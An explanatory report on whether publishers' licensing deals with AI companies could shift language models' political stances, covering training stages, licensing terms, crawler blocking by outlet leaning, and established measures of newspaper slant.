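# Whether licensed news archives shift the political dispositions of language models

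## How news text reaches a language model, and what a political shift would mean

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build assistants like ChatGPT on these models, which learn to predict from enormous collections of human writing, including journalism. At first the companies mostly copied news articles from the open web. Many now also pay publishers for access to current stories and to archives that can go back decades. By April 2026, AI companies and owners of copyrighted material of all kinds had signed about 280 licensing deals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The terms are mostly secret. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 publicly known data deals,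 26 of them for news, and found a disclosed price for only 16 of the 73.

Newspapers often favour one political side in their choice of words, topics and sources, which researchers call slant. A licensing deal could therefore give a publisher outsized influence over the political positions a model takes. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training one model with a publisher's licensed archive and an otherwise identical one without it, then comparing their politics. Any answer rests on indirect evidence, and interpreting that evidence depends on how articles get into a model and what would count as a political shift.

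### One article, several ways in

Suppose a city newspaper publishes an 800-word story about a council vote to cap rents. Software first splits the story into a little over a thousand tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model receives the story up to some point and assigns probabilities to the next token, a task that OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains with unfinished sentences. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token the journalist wrote becomes slightly more probable. One adjustment has almost no effect, but if thousands of articles follow "rent caps" with protected tenants, and only a few with landlords who stop building, the model will become more likely to follow "rent caps" with protected tenants too.

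The oldest route for news text into a language model is the web crawl. An automated program fetches the newspaper's page, provided the page is open and the site's robots.txt file (where the owner lists what crawlers may collect) does not forbid it. The page joins a corpus, a body of training text, which developers then filter heavily. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models whose training data are entirely public. The developers removed duplicates, sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages by a quality score. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% and showed the model the top 5% seven times. Showing a model some text more often than its natural share is called upsampling. Depending on its score, the rent story might therefore be discarded or shown to the model seven times.

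Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion text tokens for that commercial model. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collects.

The newspaper may instead keep the story behind a paywall. OpenAI states that it did not design its crawler to get around paywalls, and it wrote in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that it excludes sources it knows to have them. The developer then needs a contract to include the full story in its training data. The publisher hands over its archive, and the developer decides whether to use it in pretraining or in mid-training, a later and shorter stage that continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective corpus.

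That choice matters a good deal, as the archive of one large publisher shows. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, gathered 21.7 million articles that the Swedish group Bonnier News had published since 1991. Cleaning left 14.6 million, or 8.5 billion tokens. Spread through Olmo 3's pretraining, an archive of that size would make up about 0.14% of the text; repeated seven times, about 1%. In mid-training, where Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, a single pass would take up 8.5%, more than all but four of the 24 sources in the actual mix. (These are rough figures, since different models cut text into tokens differently.)

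Small amounts of text can also have a large effect at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues raised a mathematics test score by 13.2 points with 1.14 billion tokens of problems and solutions, mixed in equal parts with web text. But they had modelled those problems on the test's practice set, whereas newspapers don't write articles to change a model's answers to a political questionnaire.

After mid-training the developer has a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that this took 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3. News can enter at this stage too, if the developer has another model write a question and answer based on a story. Ettinger and colleagues made question-and-answer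 text from Reddit and Wikipedia in a similar way, but for mid-training. OpenAI reports that it generates synthetic examples for following instructions, but not whether it makes them from news articles. If it does, modest quantities could matter. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier work in which even small amounts of ideologically slanted example data shifted a model's positions, including on other topics.

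The remaining route is retrieval, which changes a model's answer without changing its weights. When a user asks what the council decided, for example, software finds the news story and gives its text to the model along with the question, and the model answers from it. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect pages for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, to collect them for search, so a newspaper can block the first and allow the second.

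Contracts can also separate training rights, which let a company train models on articles, from display rights, which let it quote, summarise or link to them in answers. Displaying articles cannot change how a model answers a question about rent control when no article is in its context, but training on them at any stage can, whether they were licensed or crawled.

### Political disposition, and what resembles it

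A model's political disposition is the set of positions it tends to take or favour on contested issues when nobody has put a source text before it. Researchers measure it by asking, many times over. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, one of them proposing free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They varied the wording of each statement and the instructions around it, then sampled every version 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. From these they computed a stance for each model *m* on each policy *p*:

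$$\text{Stance}(p,m)=\frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p} a_{p,j}\,r_{m,j}$$

*J<sub>p</sub>* is the set of statements that bear on the policy. The term *a* is +1 if agreeing with statement *j* means favouring the policy and −1 if it means opposing it, and *r* is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1. A score near either extreme means that the model takes the same side almost every time. A score near zero means that its answers waver, or that it takes firm but opposite sides on different statements. Ceron and colleagues chose the word "stance" over "bias" because people tend to hear "bias" as a fault that needs correcting.

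A licensed archive could add to a model's knowledge of events or change its style without changing this number. When Borggren and colleagues trained an existing model further on a mixture made up mostly of the Bonnier archive, its score on a test of facts about Sweden roughly doubled, from about 21 to 41 or 42 depending on the training method. Its headlines and opening paragraphs also became more like the ones the newspapers had printed. Borggren and colleagues did not test the model's politics, so it is unknown whether its disposition changed too. A model can accurately report which parties voted for a rent cap, in brisk newspaper prose, without favouring rent caps. A gain on a knowledge test is therefore not evidence of a political shift, although knowledge and disposition are not fully separate, since the facts a model has learned affect which arguments it can produce, and choosing which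 facts to print is part of slant.

A model's choice of sources can also be mistaken for its politics. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 20 outlets supplied 67.3% of all news citations in OpenAI's search models. Some of that concentration may come from preferences in the model itself. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) swapped the outlet names attached to news stories and found that most of the models favored certain outlets whatever the politics of the story. They still selected stories with a right-leaning perspective when those stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. That preference is in the model's weights, but it concerns which outlets to trust rather than political issues such as rents.

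Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) found in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* that news sites that blocked the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity lost 46–48% of the visitors Perplexity had been sending them. The outlets that block AI crawlers are disproportionately large, reliable and centrist-to-left, so the blocking shifted the pool of sources available to ChatGPT and Perplexity to the right, regardless of how the models were trained.

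### What the licence itself adds

The effect to measure is the licence's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between the model trained with a publisher's licensed text and the model the developer would have trained without the licence. For political disposition, this is the first model's stance on each policy minus the second's. Developers make such comparisons at small scale and call them data ablations. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, compares models of 1.2 billion parameters (weights) that differ in a single decision about the data. Doing the same for a commercial model would require training it twice.

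A publisher can be prominent in a corpus even if licensing its archive adds very little new text. Suppose the archive holds 8.5 billion tokens. If crawlers had already collected 90% of them, the licence adds 0.85 billion. If the archive was behind a paywall and crawlers had collected only 10%, the licence adds 7.65 billion, nine times as much. OpenAI states that it does not pursue partnerships solely for publicly available data, which suggests that the archives it takes in are mostly of the second kind. A licence can also increase the weight of articles already in the corpus, if the developer repeats them more often because it now has a clean, well-labelled copy.

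It is hard to say what would have happened without the licence. OpenAI points out that people quote, remix and repost content across many sites, so the model would have learned some of the paywalled reporting anyway. The same is largely true of a free newspaper that blocks GPTBot. The developer would also have used other text in place of the licensed archive. If that text came from a rival newspaper with the same slant, the licence could supply billions of new tokens without changing the model's disposition.

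OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so an archive's influence does not automatically accumulate from one model to the next. But the company made some of GPT-6 Astra's training text with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and such text could pass on a political lean that the older models had picked up. No one knows how much of that lean it would pass on.

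### The four links

For a licence to shift a model's political disposition, all of the following must hold.

1. **The licence covers training, and the company uses that right.** Public statements are often vague about this. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), for instance, mentions permission to display articles and "to enhance its products", but not training by name. Of other news partners' articles OpenAI wrote that it may train on them "to better surface relevant publisher content to users" and to improve tools for newsrooms, which is a narrower purpose than general pretraining. Google does list commercially licensed data among the training sources of its Gemini 3 Pro model, in a passage that Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes, without identifying the licensors there. The summaries of training data that EU law now requires do not settle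 the matter either. Asked whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements for GPT-6 Astra's data, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but "other". The researchers behind AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, who grade these summaries, gave that one a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

2. **The licence adds text that the model would not otherwise have had, or more weight for it.** Some publishers were well represented long before anyone paid them: *The New York Times* found that its articles made up 1.2% of a recreated early OpenAI training set, as Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) recounts.

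3. **The added text leans differently from the rest of the corpus.** The comparison is with what the model reads anyway, and not with the political centre. A strongly slanted archive that matches its surroundings may change nothing, while a mild one that runs against them could pull. The answer can also differ by issue, since a newspaper may depart from the rest of the corpus on taxes and agree with it on immigration.

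4. **The lean survives post-training.** There is some reason to think that it can. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stances pointed the same way before and after post-training and differed only in strength. That is a single model family, however, and the example answers used in its post-training leaned the same way as the pretraining text, so the result cannot show what happens when the two pull in opposite directions. Nor does their study establish that the training data caused the stances, since it reports correlations.

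A single broken link is enough to stop the effect, and most of the available evidence bears on only one or two links. Contracts and company disclosures are evidence about the first link, and studies of what corpora contain are evidence about the second. Measurements of newspaper slant help with the third only when combined with measurements of the corpus. Experiments that train models on partisan news assume the first two links hold and test the effect of slanted text once it is in the training data. Some of these experiments also include post-training. Auditors of finished assistants observe only the end of the chain, where any effect of a licensed archive is mixed with the effects of everything else that went into the model.

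## Which publishers license their articles and which refuse

In July 2023 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, licensed part of its archive to OpenAI for training, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*. That December *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for training on its articles without permission. Many publishers now license their articles to some companies while suing others. The *Times* made a $100 million arrangement with Google before it sued OpenAI, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), and it licensed its journalism to Amazon in 2025.

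A publisher that refuses to license its articles is usually refusing one buyer, or one buyer's terms. The Canadian publishers Postmedia and *The Globe and Mail*, for example, were among the plaintiffs who sued Anthropic in October 2026 over the development of its Claude models, as *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* reports in Editor and Publisher. By the end of November, both were partners in Apple's new programme for news in its Siri assistant, according to the list in Voorhees's *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*.

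### The main agreements

*Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of publishers' lawsuits against AI companies and deals with them, kept for the trade publication Press Gazette. By June 2026 it included an agreement between Meta and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and another between Amazon and Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express* in Britain. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* had also settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial deal with it.

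Reach signed with Google in October (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*). Just before the American midterm elections in November, Anthropic bought polling data for election night from the AP, its first payment to a news publisher, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. Apple announced its partnerships for Siri on 30 November.

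The table lists the main terms that have become public. A dash means the announcement or news report does not mention the point. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the price of Amazon's agreement with the *Times*.

| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported price | Archive included | Training or display | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | — | Part of it | Training | *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* |
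| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | — | — | Both | Joint announcement |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | April 2024 | — | — | Display; training unclear | Joint announcement |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | $250m over five years | Yes | Display; training unclear | OpenAI; The Media Copilot for the price |
| Associated Press | Google | January 2025 | — | No, a real-time feed | Supply to the Gemini assistant | Ehsan |
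| *The Washington Post* | OpenAI | April 2025 | — | — | Display | Joint announcement |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25m a year | — | Both | Joint announcement |
| CNN, Fox News, the Daily Caller and others | Meta | December 2025 | — | — | Display | Meta's announcement |
| News Corp | Meta | By June 2026 | Up to $50m a year | — | Use in "AI products"; training unclear | Tobitt |
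| Reach | Amazon | 2026 | Varies with use | — | Unclear | Tobitt |
| *Folha* | OpenAI | By June 2026 | — | — | — | Tobitt |
| Reach | Google | October 2026 | — | — | "Enhanced content rights"; unclear | Abu-Fadel |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | November 2026 | — | — | Election-night data for answers | Ehsan |
| AP, CNN, BBC, Newsmax and others | Apple | November 2026 | — | Yes | Display | Apple; Voorhees for the list |

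### What the wording leaves open

Few of the parties were explicit about training. Amazon and the *Times* said that Amazon may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa assistant, and may train its own models on the articles. Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild*, Politico and Business Insider, also announced that its journalism would help train OpenAI's models. *The Washington Post* and OpenAI described only summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT. The *Financial Times* announced that its journalism would make OpenAI's models more useful, which could mean training or retrieval.

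The News Corp agreement is the hardest to interpret and, at about $50 million a year, one of the largest. OpenAI listed 15 titles, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London, the *New York Post*, *The Sun* and *The Australian*, and wrote that it would receive "current and archived content" from them. The announcement does not mention training, but within days *AI companies freeze out partisan media* (Tani, 2024) described the agreement as a licence "to train AI".

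Apple's agreements cover old articles, which is consistent with training on them but does not establish it, because old articles are also useful for answering questions about history. Apple wrote that "past and real-time reporting" would go into Siri's responses.

The 2026 agreements are no clearer about whether they cover training or only display. Google obtained "enhanced content rights" from Reach, but the phrase is too vague to show which uses are allowed. Amazon's agreement with Reach covers both Alexa and Nova, Amazon's family of models. The inclusion of Nova hints at training, but Amazon pays by use, which fits display better. Amazon can count how often an article contributes to an answer, but it cannot easily count how often a trained model draws on one.

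Only three of the agreements in the table are on record as covering training: the AP's and Axel Springer's with OpenAI, and the *Times*'s with Amazon. These agreements allow the companies to train on the articles, but the public doesn't know whether they have done so, at which stage, or how many times.

### Whose politics the money reaches

Tani, writing for the news site Semafor in May 2024, argued that AI companies were paying the establishment press and passing over partisan outlets. OpenAI had by then signed with the AP, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, publishers he placed between centre-left and centre-right. The most obviously right-leaning title among them was the *New York Post*, which was included in the News Corp deal. An executive at the Daily Wire, founded by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, told Tani that no AI company had approached the site. The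 left-leaning HuffPost had no offer from OpenAI either, although its owner, BuzzFeed, was already working with the company on other things.

Tani thought AI companies had a commercial motive for buying from publishers with a reputation for accuracy, since they wanted assistants that were less likely to repeat rubbish. He expected this to restore some of the political and cultural power that the older press had lost to partisan sites on social media. Neil Patel, co-founder of the conservative Daily Caller, told Tani that the companies were "focusing exclusively on training AI models using left leaning news sources" and that the resulting systems would be badly biased.

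Partisan outlets can now get licensing contracts. When Meta announced a group of agreements in December 2025, the publishers included Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and the Daily Caller, as well as CNN and *Le Monde*. Apple's first list of publishers includes Newsmax, a right-wing American broadcaster, along with CNN, the BBC and *The Guardian*. Establishment publishers still make up most of both lists.

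The later agreements do little to test Patel's claim about bias. Meta and Apple bought articles to use in answers, which does not by itself change a model's disposition. The three publishers on record as selling training rights are all of the kind Tani described. If licensed text affects dispositions, the text most likely to do so still comes from the establishment press.

A partisan site can get into a training corpus without a contract by letting AI crawlers in. Tani reported that the Daily Wire did this deliberately, partly to keep AI models from absorbing the slant of mainstream newsrooms. In 2024, the Daily Caller was blocking AI crawlers while its co-founder complained about its exclusion from the payments, so it had partly chosen to be left out of the training data.

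The political balance of licensed news can also vary by country. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Google, in his account, signs a handful more. In English, several licensed publishers with different politics partly offset each other. In a smaller language, one group's archive could be the only licensed news, and if the model was trained on little other text in that language, that text would offset a consistent slant in the archive less. If a single licence has a disproportionate effect anywhere, it is therefore more likely to be in a small-language market than in the United States. This is an inference from Chinnappa's impression, since OpenAI has not published a signing policy.

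Almost the entire Danish news industry bargains through one organisation, DPCMO, and as of early 2026 no Danish publisher had made its own agreement with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for them. In February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the training continued until at least the summer of 2024. If that is right, the models were trained on the Danish press as a whole, and no contract favoured any one newspaper.

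A collective licence would also give no single slant much of an advantage, because it would add hundreds of publishers at once. The RSL Collective, a non-profit with about 1,500 media members, plans to offer AI companies all its members' content at a single price, although the plan was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that the SPUR coalition had gained more than 40 members. SPUR is less relevant here because it sets common standards and leaves its members free to sign their own contracts.

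### From training rights to display rights

Licensing deals have meanwhile shifted away from training and towards uses that matter less for a model's disposition. Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast on media and technology, keeps a spreadsheet of 99 licensing deals, some of them with companies outside news such as Yelp. He told The Media Copilot in September 2026 that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By his count, training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals.

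Those two figures measure different things. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the share of deals that permit training may have fallen much less than it appears. Kelly does not think training deals are finished, but he expects more of the money to go to using articles to answer users' questions.

Google announced its first AI agreements with publishers in December 2025. Tobitt notes that they do not mention licensing, and Google describes them as extensions of its existing commercial partnerships. In October, Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reported that the large agreements seem to be slowing down and quoted one publishing executive as saying that talks with AI companies had almost stopped. Payment by use is replacing these agreements. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had let publishers charge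 a crawler for each page it fetched. In July 2026 it switched to a system that pays publishers when their content contributes to an answer, and Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes.

The courts may push buyers further in this direction. American AI companies argue that training is fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Media executives said in August that Anthropic also considered training fair use and had no plans to license anything. Its first payment, three months later, was for fresh election data.

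If OpenAI won, developers would have one less reason to buy training rights, because they would already have permission. But the ruling would not give them access to paywalled articles, and they would still need publishers to provide complete, well-organised archives. Training licences might then become rarer, though the remaining ones might supply more text that models would otherwise lack.

Articles licensed for display may also end up in training data. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, point out that an article fetched to answer a question becomes part of a conversation, and that some companies train on conversations with users. Nobody outside the companies knows how much news text enters training this way. The articles would be mixed with the model's summaries and the user's replies, so they would be a poor substitute for an archive.

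### Who withholds text

Publishers began blocking AI crawlers in August 2023, when OpenAI explained how to exclude its crawler, GPTBot, using robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites and found that most of those from large AI companies complied. The only major training crawler that failed to comply was from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

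The best evidence on how blocking varies with political leaning comes from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). The study compared the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for political leaning and factual reliability. Overall, 34.2% of the outlets blocked GPTBot. The share was 58.0% among outlets rated neutral, 19.6% among left-leaning outlets and 4.1% among right-leaning ones.

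The outlets differed even more by reliability. OpenAI's crawlers were blocked by 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found a similar gap using the same rating website. In its sample, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The gap is recent, as 23% of reputable sites did so in September 2023.

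A second test by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggests that the open web does not now lean right. They classified the audiences of about 15,200 websites of all kinds by the proportions of registered Democrats and Republicans who had shared each site's links on Twitter. Sites with strongly Democratic and strongly Republican audiences blocked GPTBot at nearly the same rate, 7.3% and 7.0% respectively, compared with 18.5% of sites with a politically balanced audience.

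Both measures show moderate sources blocking more, but only one shows a difference between left and right. Part of that difference may reflect the outlets' reliability or size more than their politics. A small site with no legal department and a very low reliability rating has little to sell and little reason to withhold its text.

It is harder to establish whether the blocking has already changed training corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, a filtered English-language selection from Common Crawl that developers use for pretraining. They give several figures for the growth of what they call hyperpartisan text, each based on a different comparison.

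| How they classified the text | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By the outlet's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check | 2020 release against 2025 release | Right from 19.3% to 24.8%; left from 18.9% to 22.4% |
| By the political balance of the site's audience | 2020 against 2025 | Both sides together from 27.7% to 31.0% |
| Apparently by audience | Before 2023 against after 2023 | Left up 54.6% and right up 43.5% in relative terms; balanced sites down 11.3% |

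All three rows show partisan text becoming more common. They differ on which side gained more, and the last implies much faster growth than the second, even though both seem to use the same classification. The percentages in the first row are more likely to be shares of the text from rated outlets than of all of FineWeb, because by the same ratings highly factual outlets supplied less than half of one per cent of FineWeb's tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not specify which they mean.

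They also do not claim that blocking caused the change. Partisan sites may have published more, or FineWeb's filters may have treated them differently from year to year. Based on the figures, the text available to crawlers has probably become somewhat more partisan, with a smaller share coming from centrist sites.

Robots.txt files may understate how much text publishers want to withhold. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an earlier audit of C4, another corpus made from Common Crawl, which found that robots.txt restricted 5% of the text while the websites' terms of service restricted 45%. Sites that limit access to subscribers can still be targeted by scrapers. Fiona Spooner of the *Financial Times*, quoted by Pachal, described a single trial subscription that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses, apparently to obtain the archive without a contract.

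### The traces of an agreement

Robots.txt files are public, and Common Crawl keeps old copies of them, so a change in a publisher's file can reveal a deal whose terms are secret. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular websites from October 2022 to October 2024. After August 2023, 484 removed restrictions on GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had just signed deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker* and *Vanity Fair*, and Dotdash Meredith, which publishes *People* and Investopedia.

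Some publishers allowed only one company's crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allowed OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly disallowed others. All six belong to groups that have signed agreements with OpenAI.

Robots.txt files help clarify contracts with vague wording. OpenAI uses a separate crawler for search, so a publisher that also admits GPTBot is permitting the collection of training data, even if the press release left this out. The robots.txt files of News Corp's titles are therefore some evidence that training is allowed, but weaker evidence than a contract clause would be, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refer to OpenAI's crawlers in general without naming GPTBot.

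The method also produces false alarms. In May 2024, more than ten websites owned by the publisher Future, including TechRadar, stopped restricting GPTBot and changed nothing else in their files. Liu and colleagues took this as a possible sign of a private deal, but in August Future's chief executive said on a podcast that the company had no partnership with OpenAI.

A publisher might also reopen its site to AI crawlers to regain readers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top news publishers blocked the crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Weekly visits to these publishers fell by about 7% within six weeks, relative to publishers that had not yet blocked the crawlers or never did. A panel of human readers showed a drop of similar size, though with more uncertainty, so the decline was probably not just in bot traffic.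 Zhao and Berman suggest that readers were less likely to come across a newspaper that assistants no longer mentioned. Some publishers unblocked the crawlers in 2024, possibly for this reason.

Liu and colleagues counted only 79 sites whose robots.txt files explicitly allowed GPTBot. Licensing agreements account for some of these, but others were popular right-wing misinformation sites. Liu and colleagues suspect that the owners of those sites want models to learn from what they publish. A robots.txt file may not reflect a licensing agreement, because a publisher that delivers its archive as files doesn't need to allow a crawler.

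### Why a licensed outlet counts for more when its rivals block

Suppose a language has 20 news outlets with archives of equal size. Ten are moderate, five lean left and five lean right. If all of them allow crawlers, each supplies 5% of the news text in a corpus, and the moderate outlets supply half.

If the 20 outlets block at roughly the rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured with the outlet ratings, six of the ten moderate outlets block, along with one on the left and none on the right. The moderates' share of the remaining 13 outlets is 31%, down from 50%. If one of the six blocked moderates then licenses its archive for training, the moderates' share rises to 36% of 14 outlets. The licensed outlet now supplies 7% of all the news text and a fifth of the moderate text, compared with a tenth of the moderate text if every outlet were open. Any lean it has, such as towards lower taxes,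 therefore counts for twice as much in the average of the training text from moderate newspapers.

The licence in this example moves the news text as a whole back towards the centre, because the blocking had removed moderate text. It also makes one newspaper's version of moderation represent those of all six that had blocked access. A critic who compares the licensed model with a perfectly balanced corpus will notice this second effect, but may miss that without the licence the model would have been trained on relatively more text from partisan outlets.

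Real corpora dilute the effect. A newspaper that began blocking crawlers in 2023 had usually left years of articles open, and the old crawls are still available. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from domains that now block Common Crawl from fetching those same pages. The licensed outlet's advantage would therefore be greatest for recent events and for articles that were always behind a paywall, and smallest for older events such as the politics of 2015. Rewritten and syndicated copies reduce the advantage further, particularly for an agency like the AP, whose stories are written for other outlets to print.

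News is also a small part of a model's training data, so doubling one newspaper's share of the moderate press may barely change its share of the corpus. Blocking and licensing determine which text is available, but the developer can still change both shares by repeating the licensed archive several times or by sampling more heavily from moderate outlets that remain open.

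## How newspaper slant is measured, and how far owners change it

Researchers measure newspaper slant in several ways, which give conflicting results for some of the titles in the largest licensing deals. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp licensed to OpenAI, is the most liberal of six American newspapers on one well-known measure and the second most conservative on another. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a licensed archive appears to lean differently from the rest of a training corpus.

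### Phrases that politicians use

One family of measures compares newspapers with politicians. As Puglisi and Snyder (2015) put it in *The Balanced US Press*, an outlet that talks like conservatives can be classified as conservative. The most influential of these measures comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which scored 433 American dailies that together had 74% of the country's daily newspaper circulation.

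They began with the two- and three-word phrases that members of Congress used in 2005, and dropped those that newspapers almost never print or print constantly. From the rest they kept the 1,000 phrases that scored highest on a statistical test, which favours phrases that are common and used much more by one party than the other. The Republican list included "death tax", "war on terror" and "personal accounts", and the Democratic list included "tax breaks", "war in Iraq" and "private accounts".

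For each phrase *p*, they then fitted a straight line that relates how often a member of Congress used it to how Republican the member's constituency was, measured by George W. Bush's share of its vote in 2004. The line has an intercept *a<sub>p</sub>* and a slope *b<sub>p</sub>*. A newspaper's score is

$$\hat y_n=\frac{\sum_p b_p\,(\tilde f_{pn}-a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}$$

where *f̃<sub>pn</sub>* is the phrase's share of all the newspaper's uses of the 1,000 phrases. Phrases that right-wing members favour have a positive slope, so frequent use of them raises the score. A phrase with a slope of zero has no effect. The score estimates what share of the vote Bush would have won in the newspaper's constituency if the newspaper were a member of Congress. The average paper scored 0.47.

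The arithmetic is easier to follow with only two phrases. In 2005 Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax", the ordinary name for the same tax, 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. "Death tax" made up 89% of Republican references and 15% of Democratic ones. If the average Democrat scores 0 and the average Republican scores 1, "death tax" has an intercept of 0.15 and a slope of 0.74, and "estate tax" has an intercept of 0.85 and a slope of −0.74. *The Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so "death tax" was 7% of its references and the paper's score is (0.07 − 0.15) / 0.74, or −0.11. *The Washington Times* used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often, so its score is 0.38.

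The two papers are in the expected order, but their positions look odd. *The Washington Times*, which readers rate as conservative, is closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and the *Post* is to the left of the average Democrat. A reporter may write "estate tax", a phrase Democrats favor, simply because that is the tax's name. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore use the index to compare newspapers with each other, not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

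The full index is also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with their known politics was 0.61. Squaring that gives 37%, so if newspapers are similar, about 63% of the measured variation between them is noise. They had to drop one paper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that score came from a single phrase, "African American", which strongly predicts liberal politics in Congress. They also could not fully separate news from opinion. They searched only for news stories, but in a check of seven phrases, about 22% of the hits were clearly or possibly opinion, and for "death tax" about half were.

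### Think tanks that reporters cite

Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, compared politicians and journalists by the organisations they quote. They counted citations of think tanks and pressure groups by members of Congress between 1993 and 2002, and by 20 news outlets. Each member had a score based on ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that grades votes in Congress, with higher scores for more liberal members. In the model, a speaker with score *x* who cites somebody chooses group *j* with probability

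$$P_j(x)=\frac{e^{a_j+b_jx}}{\sum_k e^{a_k+b_kx}}$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* reflects how often speakers of all kinds cite the group, and *b<sub>j</sub>* reflects how fast its appeal grows with how liberal the speaker is. The estimates of *b* were 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute. If one speaker is 50 points more liberal than another, their ratio of Brookings citations to American Enterprise Institute citations would be about 1.8 times as high. An outlet's score is the value of *x* that best fits its citations.

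The average American voter scored about 50 on this measure, the average Democrat in Congress 84, and *The New York Times* 73.7. Only *The Washington Times* and one Fox News programme were to the right of the average member of Congress.

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to judge whether a think tank is left-wing. But it assumes that reporters and legislators cite think tanks for the same reasons, and they may not. A senator wants support for a bill, while a reporter on deadline may want an available expert who understands it. This difference matters for groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Members of Congress who cited it had an average score of 49.8, which would put this civil-rights group in the political centre, because conservatives liked to quote its opposition to a campaign finance bill. One Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, supplied more than an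 eighth of its citations, and without him the average was 55.9.

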